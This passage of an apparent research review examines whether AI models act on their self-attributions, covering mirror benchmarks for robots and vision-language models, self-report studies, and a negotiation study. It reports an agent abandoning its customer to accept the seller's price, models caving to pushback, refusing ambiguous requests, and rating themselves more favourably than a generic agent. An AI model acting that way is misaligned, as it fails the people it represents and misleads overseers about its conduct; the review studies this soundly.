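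|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 17 | 1 | 6 | 2–6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 9 | 2 | 10 | 15 | 0–2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 4 | 11 | 13 | 0–4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7 | 2 | 12 | 7 | 0–2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 11 | 10 | 0 | 13 | 2–10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 8 | 6 | 20 | 7–8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 5 | 8 | 17 | 1–5 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 5 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 0–1 |
| All models | 56 | 49 | 63 | 107 | 12–38 |

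More than half of the failures were unfinished episodes. Between 12 and 38 of the 168 episodes (7% to 23%) had a correct statement followed by a wrong cube, compared with an average gap of 30%.

Ministral and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar attribution and success rates but failed in quite different ways. Ministral failed in at least 11 episodes where it had stated its colour correctly, but it selected a wrong cube only once, so nearly all of its gap comes from not finishing. Flash stated its true colour in all but one episode, so at least seven of its eight wrong choices came after a correct statement.

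These counts come from rates rounded to two decimals. Only one whole number fits each model's rate, and the published standard errors agree with it. But the method assumes that the scoring program followed the written definitions, and there is reason to doubt this in two places.

GPT-5.1 has no unfinished episodes in any condition, although its episodes averaged 98.5 steps without the mirror and 99.2 in the cluttered room, where the limit was 100. The model could see how many steps it had left, so it may have chosen a cube only at the last moment. Alternatively, the program may have counted running out of steps as finishing, in which case some of GPT-5.1's ten "wrong cubes" under the false prompt were not choices.

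Gemma 4 31B apparently left 12 of its 21 episodes unfinished under the false prompt. The 21 episodes averaged only 20 steps, or 420 in total, so the unfinished ones must have averaged less than 35, far short of the limit. A malformed reply or a failed call to the model may have cut them off. If so, they are technical failures and are not evidence about self-attribution.

Completion-conditioned success is not a fair replacement for task success, either. Ministral scores 0.83 on it under the false prompt, the highest of the eight models, because it was right in five of the six episodes it ended. A robot that commits only in easy cases will look accurate by this measure. Ziliotto and colleagues treat the difference between the two rates as a sign of an unstable policy for finishing or committing, which seems right for Ministral. But the prompt also told robots to keep exploring when unsure,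 so they may have left some episodes unfinished because they were following that instruction.

### Reaching the cube

Under the prompt's rules, a robot that knows it is green can select the green cube only from within one step of it, although the published formula for success compares only colours. A robot that obeys this rule but steers badly will tend to run out of steps. It has no obvious reason to select the red cube, unless it settles for whichever cube it has reached. Poor navigation should therefore add mostly unfinished episodes, and it explains Ministral's results more easily than Flash's.

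Steering is hard enough for these models that it matters. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on following route instructions through simulated buildings, using a camera view and four basic commands. Their success rates ranged from 38% to 83%. For 12 models, some of them outside that group, the study also replaced the basic commands with a choice among suggested points to walk to, keeping the instructions and episodes the same.

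| Model | Success with basic commands | Success with suggested points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 5% | 43% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 41% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83% | 81% |

The weaker models improved a great deal, so many of their failures must have come from difficulty finding and following a path in small moves. The strongest models hardly changed. Crossing one room is easier than following a route through a building, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often the mirror robots failed to reach a cube. But Qwen 3.5 Plus is only one version older than the Qwen model in the mirror benchmark, and GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5.1, so it would be risky to assume that navigation caused none of the mirror robots' failures.

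### What the robot writes first, and what it carries forward

The prompt lists the parts of each reply in a fixed order: a description of the view, the reasoning, the action, a summary, the selected cube and finally the identification. The models produce text from left to right, so a model that keeps to this order has chosen its action and its cube before it identifies its own colour. A robot that selects the red cube for a reason other than self-identification may then identify itself as red because it has just written "red".

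The order in which a model is asked to give its reasoning and its answer can greatly affect its accuracy. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested both orders in *Thinking Out of Order*. For a conventional Qwen model with about seven billion parameters, giving the answer first lowered accuracy by up to 67% in relative terms. A model that refined all parts of its reply in parallel lost at most 14%.

The mirror prompt avoids the worst of this because it puts the reasoning before the action. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that, on mathematical problems, the harm from structured output went away whenever free reasoning came before it. So the order probably did little damage to the robot's choices. It mainly makes the final identification hard to interpret, since an identification that matched the cube would not show that the robot chose the cube because of its colour.

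Correct attribution counts only the earlier steps, when the cube entry should still be "none". Those statements may not reach the next step. Each call to the model includes only one step of written history, which Ziliotto and colleagues describe as containing the previous action and reasoning. They say that a summary also carries forward, but they do not list the identification among what the model receives again. The model also writes its summary before its identification. A robot could identify itself as green in the last line of one reply and have no record of it at the next step, unless "green" also appeared in the reasoning or the summary.

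The false prompt makes this worse. Every call repeats the line "You are a red robot", but the robot sees its green reflection only while it faces the mirror. If it then takes 30 steps to reach the cubes, the model has to copy the word "green" forward 30 times while rereading the false claim each time. A robot that then selects the red cube may have lost the fact along the way. That is still a failure, but one of memory, and it would affect a fact about the room in the same way.

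Longer histories would probably help with this, though they could also preserve early mistakes. *MOON* (2026) restarted navigation agents from identical positions with different amounts of their history. When agents were on the right route, keeping their last two steps raised success by 9.3 percentage points over keeping none, and keeping their full history raised it by 27.7. Once agents had left the route, keeping any history lowered success, by as much as 13.2 points. Many of the mirror robots began the false-prompt episodes by stating the wrong colour, so a complete record would have included both that error and the later correction.

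### Twenty-one episodes per result

Ziliotto and colleagues give a standard error with each rate, but such error bars are unreliable for samples this small. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for a proportion p in n episodes is

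(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%.

The Wilson interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash's seven successes in 21 runs from 0.17 to 0.55. The problem with the published uncertainties is clearest at the extremes. Claude stated its true colour in all 21 episodes with the plain mirror, and its published rate is 1.00 ± 0.00, as if there were no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.85 to 1.00.

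A robot that picks cubes at random has a probability of about 0.06 of getting 11 or more right out of 21. This is the sum, for j from 11 to 21, of C(21, j)(1/3)^j(2/3)^(21 − j), where C(21, j) is the number of ways to choose j episodes out of 21. Claude had 11 successes in the room without the mirror. Three models ended all or nearly all of their episodes in that room, and the chance that at least one of three random guessers would do this well is about 16%. Chance could therefore explain Claude's surprisingly high score there without any hidden clue. GPT-5.1 also had 11 successes under the false prompt, the best result in that condition. This too is only weak evidence that it did better than chance.

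The scoring rules may have produced Flash's gap under the false prompt, but the small sample size does not explain it. The statements and choices come from the same episodes, and only one episode lacks a correct statement. So 13 or 14 episodes had a correct statement but no success, and at most one had a success but no correct statement. If the two kinds of mismatch were equally likely, a split this lopsided would occur about once in a thousand times or less.

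### What is left of the gap

The failures hardest to attribute to the scoring are those in which a robot stated its true colour and then selected another cube. With other robots present, GPT-5.1 made a correct attribution in 16 episodes and succeeded in eight, so at least eight episodes contained a correct statement and ended in failure. Since GPT-5.1 supposedly finished every episode, all eight would be wrong choices. The same calculation gives at least six such episodes for Claude and five for Gemini 2.5 Pro in that condition.

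| Condition | Average gap | True colour stated, then wrong cube (minimum, out of 168) |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror present | 0.24 | 17 |
| False prompt | 0.30 | 12 |
| Other robots | 0.32 | 26 |

Across the three conditions, the minimum is 55 of 504 episodes (11%), while the average gap is 29%. GPT-5.1 accounts for 16 of the 55, so if its record of finishing is wrong, the minimum falls to 39 (8%). The true number could be much higher than either minimum.

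Even these episodes may include robots that changed their answers. If GPT-5.1 correctly stated green, later stated blue and then selected the blue cube, its choice agreed with its latest statement. With other robots present, GPT-5.1 first stated a wrong colour in five episodes and corrected itself in four of them. Ziliotto and colleagues measure changes from wrong to right but publish no measure of the reverse. Their rates are therefore compatible with anything from zero to dozens of cases in which a robot selected a cube that contradicted its latest statement.

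A model could plausibly change its mind about its colour when several robots are moving about, or when the prompt keeps repeating a false colour. This is less plausible with the plain mirror, where there was one robot and only the cubes could suggest a different colour. Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the wrong cube in 12 episodes there, at least seven of them after stating its true colour. It ended its episodes after 24 steps on average, so it clearly finished them, and it had less time than most models to lose track of its colour. This seems to be the best candidate in the data for a real failure to act on a correct self-attribution, although the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash under the false prompt is much larger.

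### A better test

The most useful improvement would be to record the last colour the robot stated before choosing a cube and compare it with the cube's colour.

| Last colour stated | Cube selected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| True colour | True colour | The robot was right about itself and acted on it, or at least in agreement with it |
| True colour | Another colour | The choice contradicted a correct self-attribution |
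| Wrong colour | The same wrong colour | The robot was mistaken about itself, and its choice was consistent with the mistake |
| Wrong colour | True colour | The robot was lucky, or changed its mind without stating it |
| Any colour | None | The robot did not finish |

The relevant rate is the share of wrong choices among episodes in which the last statement was correct and the robot selected a cube. Calculating it would require no new experiments if the logs still exist, because Ziliotto and colleagues needed the identification from every step to compute their own metrics.

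A further set of runs should tell the robot its true colour, to measure how often it fails for reasons unrelated to discovering that colour. For a fair comparison, these runs should start where a robot typically stands just after seeing its reflection, with the same number of steps left. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash selected the right cube in 40% of these runs. It stated its colour in 95% of the original episodes, so even if it always remembered and used the colour in those episodes, its expected success rate would be only about 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, close to the 0.33 it achieved. If it selected the right cube in 90% of the new runs, the expected rate would be about 0.86, and most of the gap would remain unexplained.

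The experimenters could also vary the order of the reply, putting the identification before the action in some runs, after it in others, and leaving it out of the rest. If contradictions became rarer when the colour came first, the original order would be partly responsible. This result would need careful interpretation, because writing "green" also reminds the model to pick green. The runs without an identification would show whether asking for the colour at every step changes what the robot does.

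The information the robot carries between steps needs a separate test. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) proposes removing selected parts of an agent's history, for example the agent's own descriptions of old images but not the images themselves. It also suggests using episodes with the same current view but different histories. In the mirror room, the robot could face the same three cubes in two runs, with a note from the previous step that identifies the robot as green in one run and red in the other. If the robot selects the same cube both times, its choice does not depend on the note.

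All of this would take more than 21 episodes per condition. Estimating a rate near one half to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 episodes, counting only those with a correct last statement and a selected cube. A model like Ministral, which ended six of its 21 episodes under the false prompt, would need well over 300 episodes.

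## Mirror tasks that score movement alone

Two other mirror studies score only where the agent's hand goes. They don't ask the agent what it is, and nothing it writes about itself affects its score. *MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated version of the animal mark test for vision-language models. A body with a coloured mark on it faces a mirror, and the model steers a hand towards the mark. At each step, the model receives an image from a fixed camera and moves the hand in one of six directions.

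The episode ends in success as soon as the hand comes within a set distance of the mark, so the agent does not have to declare that it has finished. This removes one source of doubt in the colour-matching benchmark. But the step limit is only ten more than the shortest possible route. Each wrong move uses two steps, one to make it and one to undo it, so a sixth wrong move makes success impossible.

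The scenes are the same at all four levels of the benchmark, and only the prompt changes.

| Level | Told that there is a mirror | Told that the mark is on its own body | Given a template for reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No | No |

Guo and colleagues compute four measures from the distance between the hand and the mark, which is the sum of the distances along the room's three axes. The starting distance is d₀, the final distance is d_T, the smallest distance at any point is d_min, and the distance that counts as reaching the mark is d_th.

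- Task success is 1 if d_T ≤ d_th, and 0 otherwise.
- Step-wise improvement is the share of moves that bring the hand closer.
- Final completion is 1 − (d_T − d_th)/(d₀ − d_th).
- Peak completion is 1 − (d_min − d_th)/(d₀ − d_th).

Suppose the hand starts 60 cm from the mark and has to come within 10 cm of it. If the hand gets as close as 20 cm and ends 50 cm away, its peak completion is 0.8 and its final completion is 0.2. If it ended 110 cm away, its final completion would be −1.

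### Results by level

People using the same images and six moves succeeded every time. Averaged over the four levels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a success rate of 0.170, the highest of the 18 models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.155. Random movement scored 0.015. The models' success rates dropped steeply between levels.

| Level | Gemini 2.5 Pro: success | Peak | Final | Claude Sonnet 4.5: success | Peak | Final |
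|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −1.07 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −1.02 |

None of the 18 models succeeded even once at level 2, where the prompt no longer mentions the mirror. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to succeed at level 3. The published rates are consistent with 66 scenes per level, which would mean that it succeeded in two of the 66 scenes and random movement succeeded in one.

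Guo and colleagues regard level 3 as the core of the mark test, because the agent has to infer that the marked body is its own. But withholding that fact did little to further worsen the stronger models' results. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 both came closer to the mark at level 3 than at level 2. This may just be because they were already failing at level 2, when they knew whose body the mark was on, so their results had little room to get worse.

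Level 0 is more informative. The prompt tells the agent about the mirror and the body and explains how to reason about them, yet the best model failed half the time, so those failures can't be due to missing facts. The agent still has to tell the real hand from the reflected one, find the mark in the reflection, work out where it is on the real body, and pick a direction. The mark appears to lie beyond the glass, so a hand that heads straight for it moves away from the body. Converting a position in a reflection into a position in the room, or on one's own body, is a spatial skill that an agent can lack even when it has been told the facts.

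It is less clear how much of the failure comes from this conversion. Guo and colleagues did not test a version in which the mark is directly visible, so some models may just be bad at steering a hand from a single picture. The type of body also mattered. At level 0, Claude succeeded in 26 of 48 scenes with a human body but only 3 of 18 with a robot body, although a mirror works the same way for both. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the robot bodies. Guo and colleagues suggest that models generally do worse with robots because their training data mostly shows people.

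### Coming close and moving away

In its failed runs at level 0, Gemini 2.5 Pro got on average about three quarters of the way to the mark at its closest and finished about half way. These figures are derived from the averages in the table by taking out the half of its episodes that succeeded, each of which counts as 1 on both completion measures. Claude's failures look almost the same. So the models often came fairly near the mark and then moved away. They can't have reached the mark and overshot it, because reaching it ends the episode.

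Peak completion has the same weakness as counting a correct colour named at any step, since it reflects only the agent's best moment. Random movement has an overall peak of 0.27 and a final completion of −0.09, a difference of 0.36, which is larger than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.24. The difference alone is therefore no evidence that an agent located the mark and then lost it. Gemini's peak of 0.88 at level 0 is much better evidence, because random movement's peak is far lower.

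Agents that never got close to the mark can also show a large difference. At level 2, Claude covered only 10% of the distance at its closest but finished about twice as far from the mark as it began, a difference of 1.17. On average, it moved away almost from the start. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 46% of the distance at the same level and lost nearly all of that progress by the end, which better fits the description of approach and retreat.

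Twelve of the 18 models, including all 11 open-weight ones, did worse than random movement on the average of the four measures. Guo and colleagues suggest that these models confuse the mirror with the self and keep steering towards the mirrored body. This would explain hands that move steadily away from the mark. But the weakest models may not have been aiming at anything. LLaVA-1.5-7B at level 1 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B at level 0 have identical scores on every measure, which is very unlikely unless both repeated the same command throughout. A hand that always moves in one direction can end up further from the mark than one that moves at random.

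### Robot arms among reflections

In the RoboDojo-Mirror benchmark, Liu and colleagues put mirrors around robot arms but did not mark the robot's body. They tested five policies (programs that turn camera images into robot movements) on eight tasks, such as stacking blocks, folding clothes and inserting tubes. Four are specialised robot policies, which ran 120 episodes in each condition. The fifth, GPT-6 Astra, is a general model that moves the arms through software tools, and it ran 40. The table gives success rates in per cent and the average drop in percentage points.

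| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5 | 21.7 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 46.9 |
| VPP2 | 72.5 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 27.5 | 40.6 |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7 | 15.8 | 10.0 | 4.2 | 56.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 10.8 |

The size of Astra's small drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20 points. Astra is still a capable robot controller overall. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) ranks it first on the wider set of RoboDojo tasks, with a 22.5% success rate against 19.3% for the best specialised policy.

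An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so Liu and colleagues also tested two of the policies with matte panels of the same shape in place of the mirrors. They report how many matched pairs of episodes failed only with the mirror and how many only with the panel. The success rates with panels can be calculated from those counts.

| Policy and set-up | Nothing added | Matte panels | Mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|
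| WALL-OSS, one surface | 67.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% |
| WALL-OSS, two surfaces | 67.5% | 34.2% | 15.0% |
| Awomo-0.5, one surface | 60.8% | 23.3% | 15.8% |
| Awomo-0.5, two surfaces | 60.8% | 39.2% | 6.7% |

With one surface, most of the drop occurred without any reflection. A plain panel lowered WALL-OSS's score by about 42 points, and the reflection lowered it by only another four. With two surfaces, the reflections lowered the score by 19 points for WALL-OSS and 33 for Awomo-0.5. Both policies did better with two panels than with one, for no obvious reason.

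The mirrors were more than a physical obstacle. Liu and colleagues looked at episodes that succeeded with no surface and with panels but failed with mirrors. In 50% to 88% of these, depending on the policy and set-up, the robot touched neither the mirror nor the panel. The mirrored tabletop is also good evidence of a visual effect because it adds no obstacle. Its unfamiliar finish may itself have confused the policies, though. In tests with a real robot arm, a mirrored tabletop cut one policy's success rate from 77.5% to 27.5% and another's from 60% to 10%.

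### How often a robot reached for a reflection

Liu and colleagues use "phantom targeting" to describe a robot acting on a reflected object as if it were real, and distinguish this from misjudging where the real object is. They saw behaviour consistent with both but did not publish a rate for either, and their indirect measures don't separate the two well.

The most striking of these measures is the empty grasp, in which the gripper closes and lifts without the target object. In three tasks on a mirrored tabletop, VPP2 made an empty grasp in 95.6% of episodes, compared with none on the ordinary tabletop, and its success rate fell from 97.8% to 4.4%. Some of these grasps may have been aimed at reflections, but a robot can also make an empty grasp by missing a real tube by two centimetres. Astra's empty grasps rose from two to four episodes in 15, while its success rate stayed at 33.3%.

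Contact with the mirror suggests phantom targeting more strongly, since a robot reaching for an object behind the mirror would keep pressing against the glass. In failures where Awomo-0.5 touched both the mirrors and the panels, it spent 32% of the episode touching the mirrors and 5% touching the panels. But there were only seven such failures.

Another experiment placed a T-shaped block against a mirror, so that the block and its reflection formed one continuous outline. The robot had to push the block away from the glass. Astra succeeded in all 15 attempts, often by changing its approach after bumping into the mirror. With the block in one position, VPP2 touched the mirror about 12 times per episode and barely moved the block. When the experimenters let the robot pass through the mirror, VPP2 succeeded in all five attempts from a starting position where it had previously failed every time.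 Liu and colleagues say a possible explanation is that VPP2 kept making movements that the glass blocked.

They also tested whether explaining the setup helps. A panel hid some blocks and cups from the robot's main camera, which could see them only in a mirror, though the wrist cameras could still see some of them directly. The prompt either left out this arrangement, mentioned it briefly or described it in detail. WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 never completed the task with any prompt. Astra touched the real cups in every episode but completed the task in one of five attempts without the explanation, none with the brief one and one with the detailed one. As at level 0 of MirrorBench, stating the facts did not fix the movement, but these samples are tiny, and the specialised policies may not be able to use an added sentence about mirrors at all.

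### Knowing about the mirror and reaching through it

People can also know that they are facing a mirror and still reach for the reflection. *Mirror agnosia* (1997) describes four lucid stroke patients who did this. When someone held up a pen so that they saw its reflection, they banged a hand against the glass or groped behind it. All four also tended to ignore objects on their left, where the real pen was, and this neglect could have caused the error.

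Binkofski, Buccino and colleagues (1999), in *Mirror Agnosia and Mirror Ataxia Constitute Different Parietal Lobe Disorders*, found the problem in 13 patients, most of whom did not have this neglect of one side. All recognised the mirror and could grasp an object they saw directly. Five reached for the reflection, and went back to doing so even after an experimenter had guided their hand to the real object. The other eight could tell real space from mirror space but made many directional errors when reaching. The first group's errors resemble phantom targeting in robots, and the second group's resemble misjudged location.

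The patients had no trouble touching parts of their own bodies while looking in the mirror. They could also do this with their eyes closed, so they probably relied on feeling where their limbs were. The models in MirrorBench have only the picture, so touching their own bodies is a harder visual problem for them than for a person.

*How to grow a self*, a review of research on self-representation, mentions rare cases of the opposite pattern, in which people with brain damage can use mirrors but do not recognise themselves in them. Together, the two patterns are better evidence for separate abilities than either is alone, though they come from different patients and tests. They do not show that models are organised in the same way.

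The best evidence on models comes from questions about photographs. In *When Depth Lies*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) marked the mirrors in each image, so the models did not have to find them, and asked where objects seen in a reflection really were. GPT-5.4 answered 17.7% of these questions correctly and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash 16.8%, while people scored 79% to 85%. The scoring is strict, since an answer must be right on every axis the question covers. If all questions covered three axes and errors were independent, 17.7% would correspond to about 56% per axis, compared with 33% for guessing. Gemini 3.8 Flash did much better at matching a reflected object to its real counterpart, scoring 48.4%. It also chose the best next movement in 39.6% of cases, against 9.7% for GPT-5.4, so a model can evidently improve at choosing movements while its spatial inference stays poor.

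The colour-matching benchmark of Ziliotto and colleagues requires little skill in telling reflected space from real space, because a green robot is still green in the mirror and can look at the cubes directly. Confusing the two spaces, like poor navigation, would mostly add unfinished episodes. It is therefore a weak explanation for Gemini 2.5 Flash's wrong choices after it had stated its colour correctly.

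### What the movements leave open

Neither study can show an attribution-action gap, because neither scores attribution. A MirrorBench agent that moves its hand towards the glass may believe that the marked body belongs to someone else, or it may know that the body is its own and misjudge the direction, and the distance measures would be the same in both cases. Success at level 3 wouldn't prove self-recognition either, since an agent could treat the mark as just another object and find it by watching which moves brought the hand closer. RoboDojo-Mirror's tasks involve no fact about the self for a policy to state, so any mismatch between belief and action would be a knowing-doing gap. Even that gap can't be identified from the study's records, because nobody asked the policies which objects were reflections.

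MirrorBench could measure both self-attribution and spatial judgement by adding two questions before each move: whose body carries the mark, and in which direction does it lie from the agent's real hand? An agent that correctly answers "mine" and "up and to the left" but then moves right has failed to act on its answers. If it answers "mine" but places the mark behind the glass, and then moves towards the mirror, the movement follows from a spatial mistake. Repeating the questions with the mark in plain view would show how much of that mistake is due to the mirror.

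## Self-descriptions compared with conduct in conversation

In conversation, a self-attribution is usually about a disposition or a role, such as being cautious or acting for a buyer. Large language models readily answer questions about these, but their answers are harder to check than a robot's claim about its own colour, because researchers have to decide what behaviour would show that a model is cautious.

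### Questionnaires designed for people

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 language models two questionnaires psychologists use with people. One measures the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the other measures self-regulation, the ability to steer one's own behaviour towards a goal. The models then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In a card game, they decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. They paired names from different social groups with good and bad words, which can reveal stereotyping. They answered factual questions and rated their confidence twice. They also gave an opinion on a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, to test whether they would give in.

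In people, extraversion is linked to taking more risks, and self-regulation to less stereotyping. In language models, only about 24% of such links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the largest models did better. For Qwen3 235B, 82% of the links ran in the same direction as in people, the only result for a single model that was clearly above chance.

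This is fairly weak evidence that the models described themselves wrongly. A model could describe its extraversion accurately and still lack the human link between extraversion and risk. Han and colleagues also estimated the links separately for each model, so the results depended on how that model's answers varied between prompts and repeated runs. If a model describes itself the same way every time, there is little variation to analyze.

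Their experiment with assigned personalities is more persuasive. When they instructed models to be agreeable, the models' self-reported agreeableness rose sharply. In a regression predicting the instruction from the answers, agreeableness had a coefficient of 3.95. The coefficient for giving in to the user's opinion was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Sycophancy did change under at least one of three wordings of the instruction, but much less than the self-reports did. Instructing models to be self-regulated likewise changed their answers but had no detectable effect on the card game. However, this test also relies on a link between traits and behavior known from people, and an agreeable person need not abandon a moral opinion.

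### Questions written for language models

Human personality traits may be the wrong terms for describing a language model. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this possibility with 300 questions about things models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered every question 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation. In one half of the runs, their answers fell into five groups of related tendencies, and the other half produced much the same groups.

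To measure behaviour, Contreras gave each of the 25 models 20 everyday prompts five times, producing 2,500 responses. A panel of three AI models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows correlations across the models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

| Tendency | Self-report and human ratings | Human and AI ratings |
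|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness: adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference: stays in scope and withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness: is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness: is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity: adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The average correlation of 0.09 has a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings can't explain a value this low, since correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 were still possible with that noise. Guardedness is the clearest case because observers agreed well on which models were cautious, yet the models' own answers didn't predict it. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

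Verbosity is a partial exception. Self-reported verbosity had a correlation of 0.40 with rated verbosity, which is a good part of the maximum the noisy ratings would allow, but with only 25 models the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Its correlation with the number of words a model wrote was only 0.12. If the self-reports reflect real behavior, it is probably how much unrequested material a model adds rather than how long its answers are.

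These correlations compare models with one another, so they would also be low if models used the five-point answer scale differently. More importantly, the answers depended on the form of the question. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios with four options, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the five-point scale (an average correlation of −0.07). A model may therefore have no single description of itself to compare with its behaviour.

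Self-reported responsiveness correlated more strongly with AI ratings (0.53) than with human ratings (0.18), though the evidence for this difference is a single, barely significant test (p = 0.04). A developer who checked self-reports only against AI ratings might think they were more accurate than a comparison with human ratings would show.

### Predictions about oneself and about AI in general

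Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, avoided the problem of different scales by having each model predict how its own behaviour varied between situations. One of their nine evaluations measured, for each academic subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, and the model had to predict each rate. Its predictions could do well if they identified the subjects in which it gave in most, even if they were too high or too low overall.

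They tested 12 models, counting three recent ones twice because they ran them with and without step-by-step reasoning. They also asked the same questions about capable AI agents in general.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
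| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing them | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing them | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the test questions helped predict a model's behavior, but asking the model about itself did not. The models seem to describe themselves using a rough theory of how AI assistants behave. On some evaluations, all the models behaved nearly alike, so this result means little there. On others, most of the reliable variation was specific to the model, so accurate self-descriptions would have differed between models.

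The only consistent effect of asking models about "you" was that their predictions were more favourable. On evaluations of harmful behaviour, models working from a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. The three recent models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) predicted their own behaviour no better than smaller models did, although the interval is wide enough to include a modest improvement.

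If a model states that it would never give in to pushback and then gives in, its self-attribution was false, so this is not an attribution-action gap. The questionnaires and prediction tests therefore mainly reveal poor monitoring and provide little evidence about whether models act on their accurate self-attributions. Agreement between self-reports and conduct would also be ambiguous. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between agreement caused by a stable state of the model and agreement caused by the self-report remaining in the prompt and influencing what the model does next.

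### Which model it is and what it can do

A model's name and abilities are easier to check than its personality. In what he labelled quick experiments, Variengien (2026, *LLMs don't know who they are*) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, after removing the system prompt that normally contains the name. The models identified their family correctly, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but could not identify their tier (Haiku, Sonnet or Opus) or version.

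Models sometimes misidentify even their own family. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that 36 of 102 models named a different language model on at least one prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked in Chinese, identified itself as ChatGPT on one prompt and as DeepSeek on another. Because one wrong answer was enough to count, this result does not show that a third of models usually misidentify themselves. Models are also poor at recognising their own writing. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), only four of ten models ever named themselves as the author of a text, and their accuracy was rarely above chance.

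Variengien also asked the models to estimate their own score on a general index of AI capability. Recent models guessed too low, and Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, gave about the same estimate as the much smaller Haiku 5.5. He then let the models use the web and write code to test themselves, but they barely revised their estimates. When they did, it was mostly because they worked out when their training data ended and concluded that they must have been released later. Variengien suggests that models' views of themselves come more from text about earlier models than from their own behaviour, which fits Blandfort and Pawar's results.

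Models can also underestimate their knowledge of single facts. Nie (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, asked models about dated American facts, such as month-end share prices and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5 answered 76% correctly but claimed to know only 38%. On facts it said it didn't know, it was right 61% of the time, when chance would give about 27%. If that rate holds across the 62% of facts it didn't claim to know, those facts account for about half of its correct answers. This mismatch is the reverse of the one in the mirror robots, because GPT-5 could use information that its self-description left out.

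### Buyers who begin to speak for the seller

Unlike an agent's traits and abilities, its role is stated outright in the prompt. An agent told that it represents the customer doesn't have to discover this, so any failure to act accordingly needs another explanation. In *Echoing*, a Salesforce study, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents negotiate with each other. They use "echoing" for cases in which an agent abandons its assigned role and adopts its partner's.

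In one hotel booking, Gemini 2.5 Flash represented the customer and GPT-4o the hotel. The hotel's agent offered to add late checkout for another $20, bringing the room to $160 a night, and asked whether to go ahead. The customer's agent replied that it had saved the offer, told the hotel's agent that it would be getting the room at that price, and asked whether it could help with anything else. The hotel's agent then confirmed the booking. In the published customer prompt, the budget is $150, each extra dollar subtracts a point, and late checkout adds three. If those settings applied here, the customer's side lost 20 points to gain three.

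Each agent had its own tools and a private prompt with its role, goals and scoring rule. Shekkizhar and colleagues paired 22 versions of the customer's agent with three of the seller's, which gave 66 configurations. These covered hotel bookings, car sales and industrial supplies, with medical consultations as a comparison. The study included over 2,500 conversations, each limited to about 12 turns per agent.

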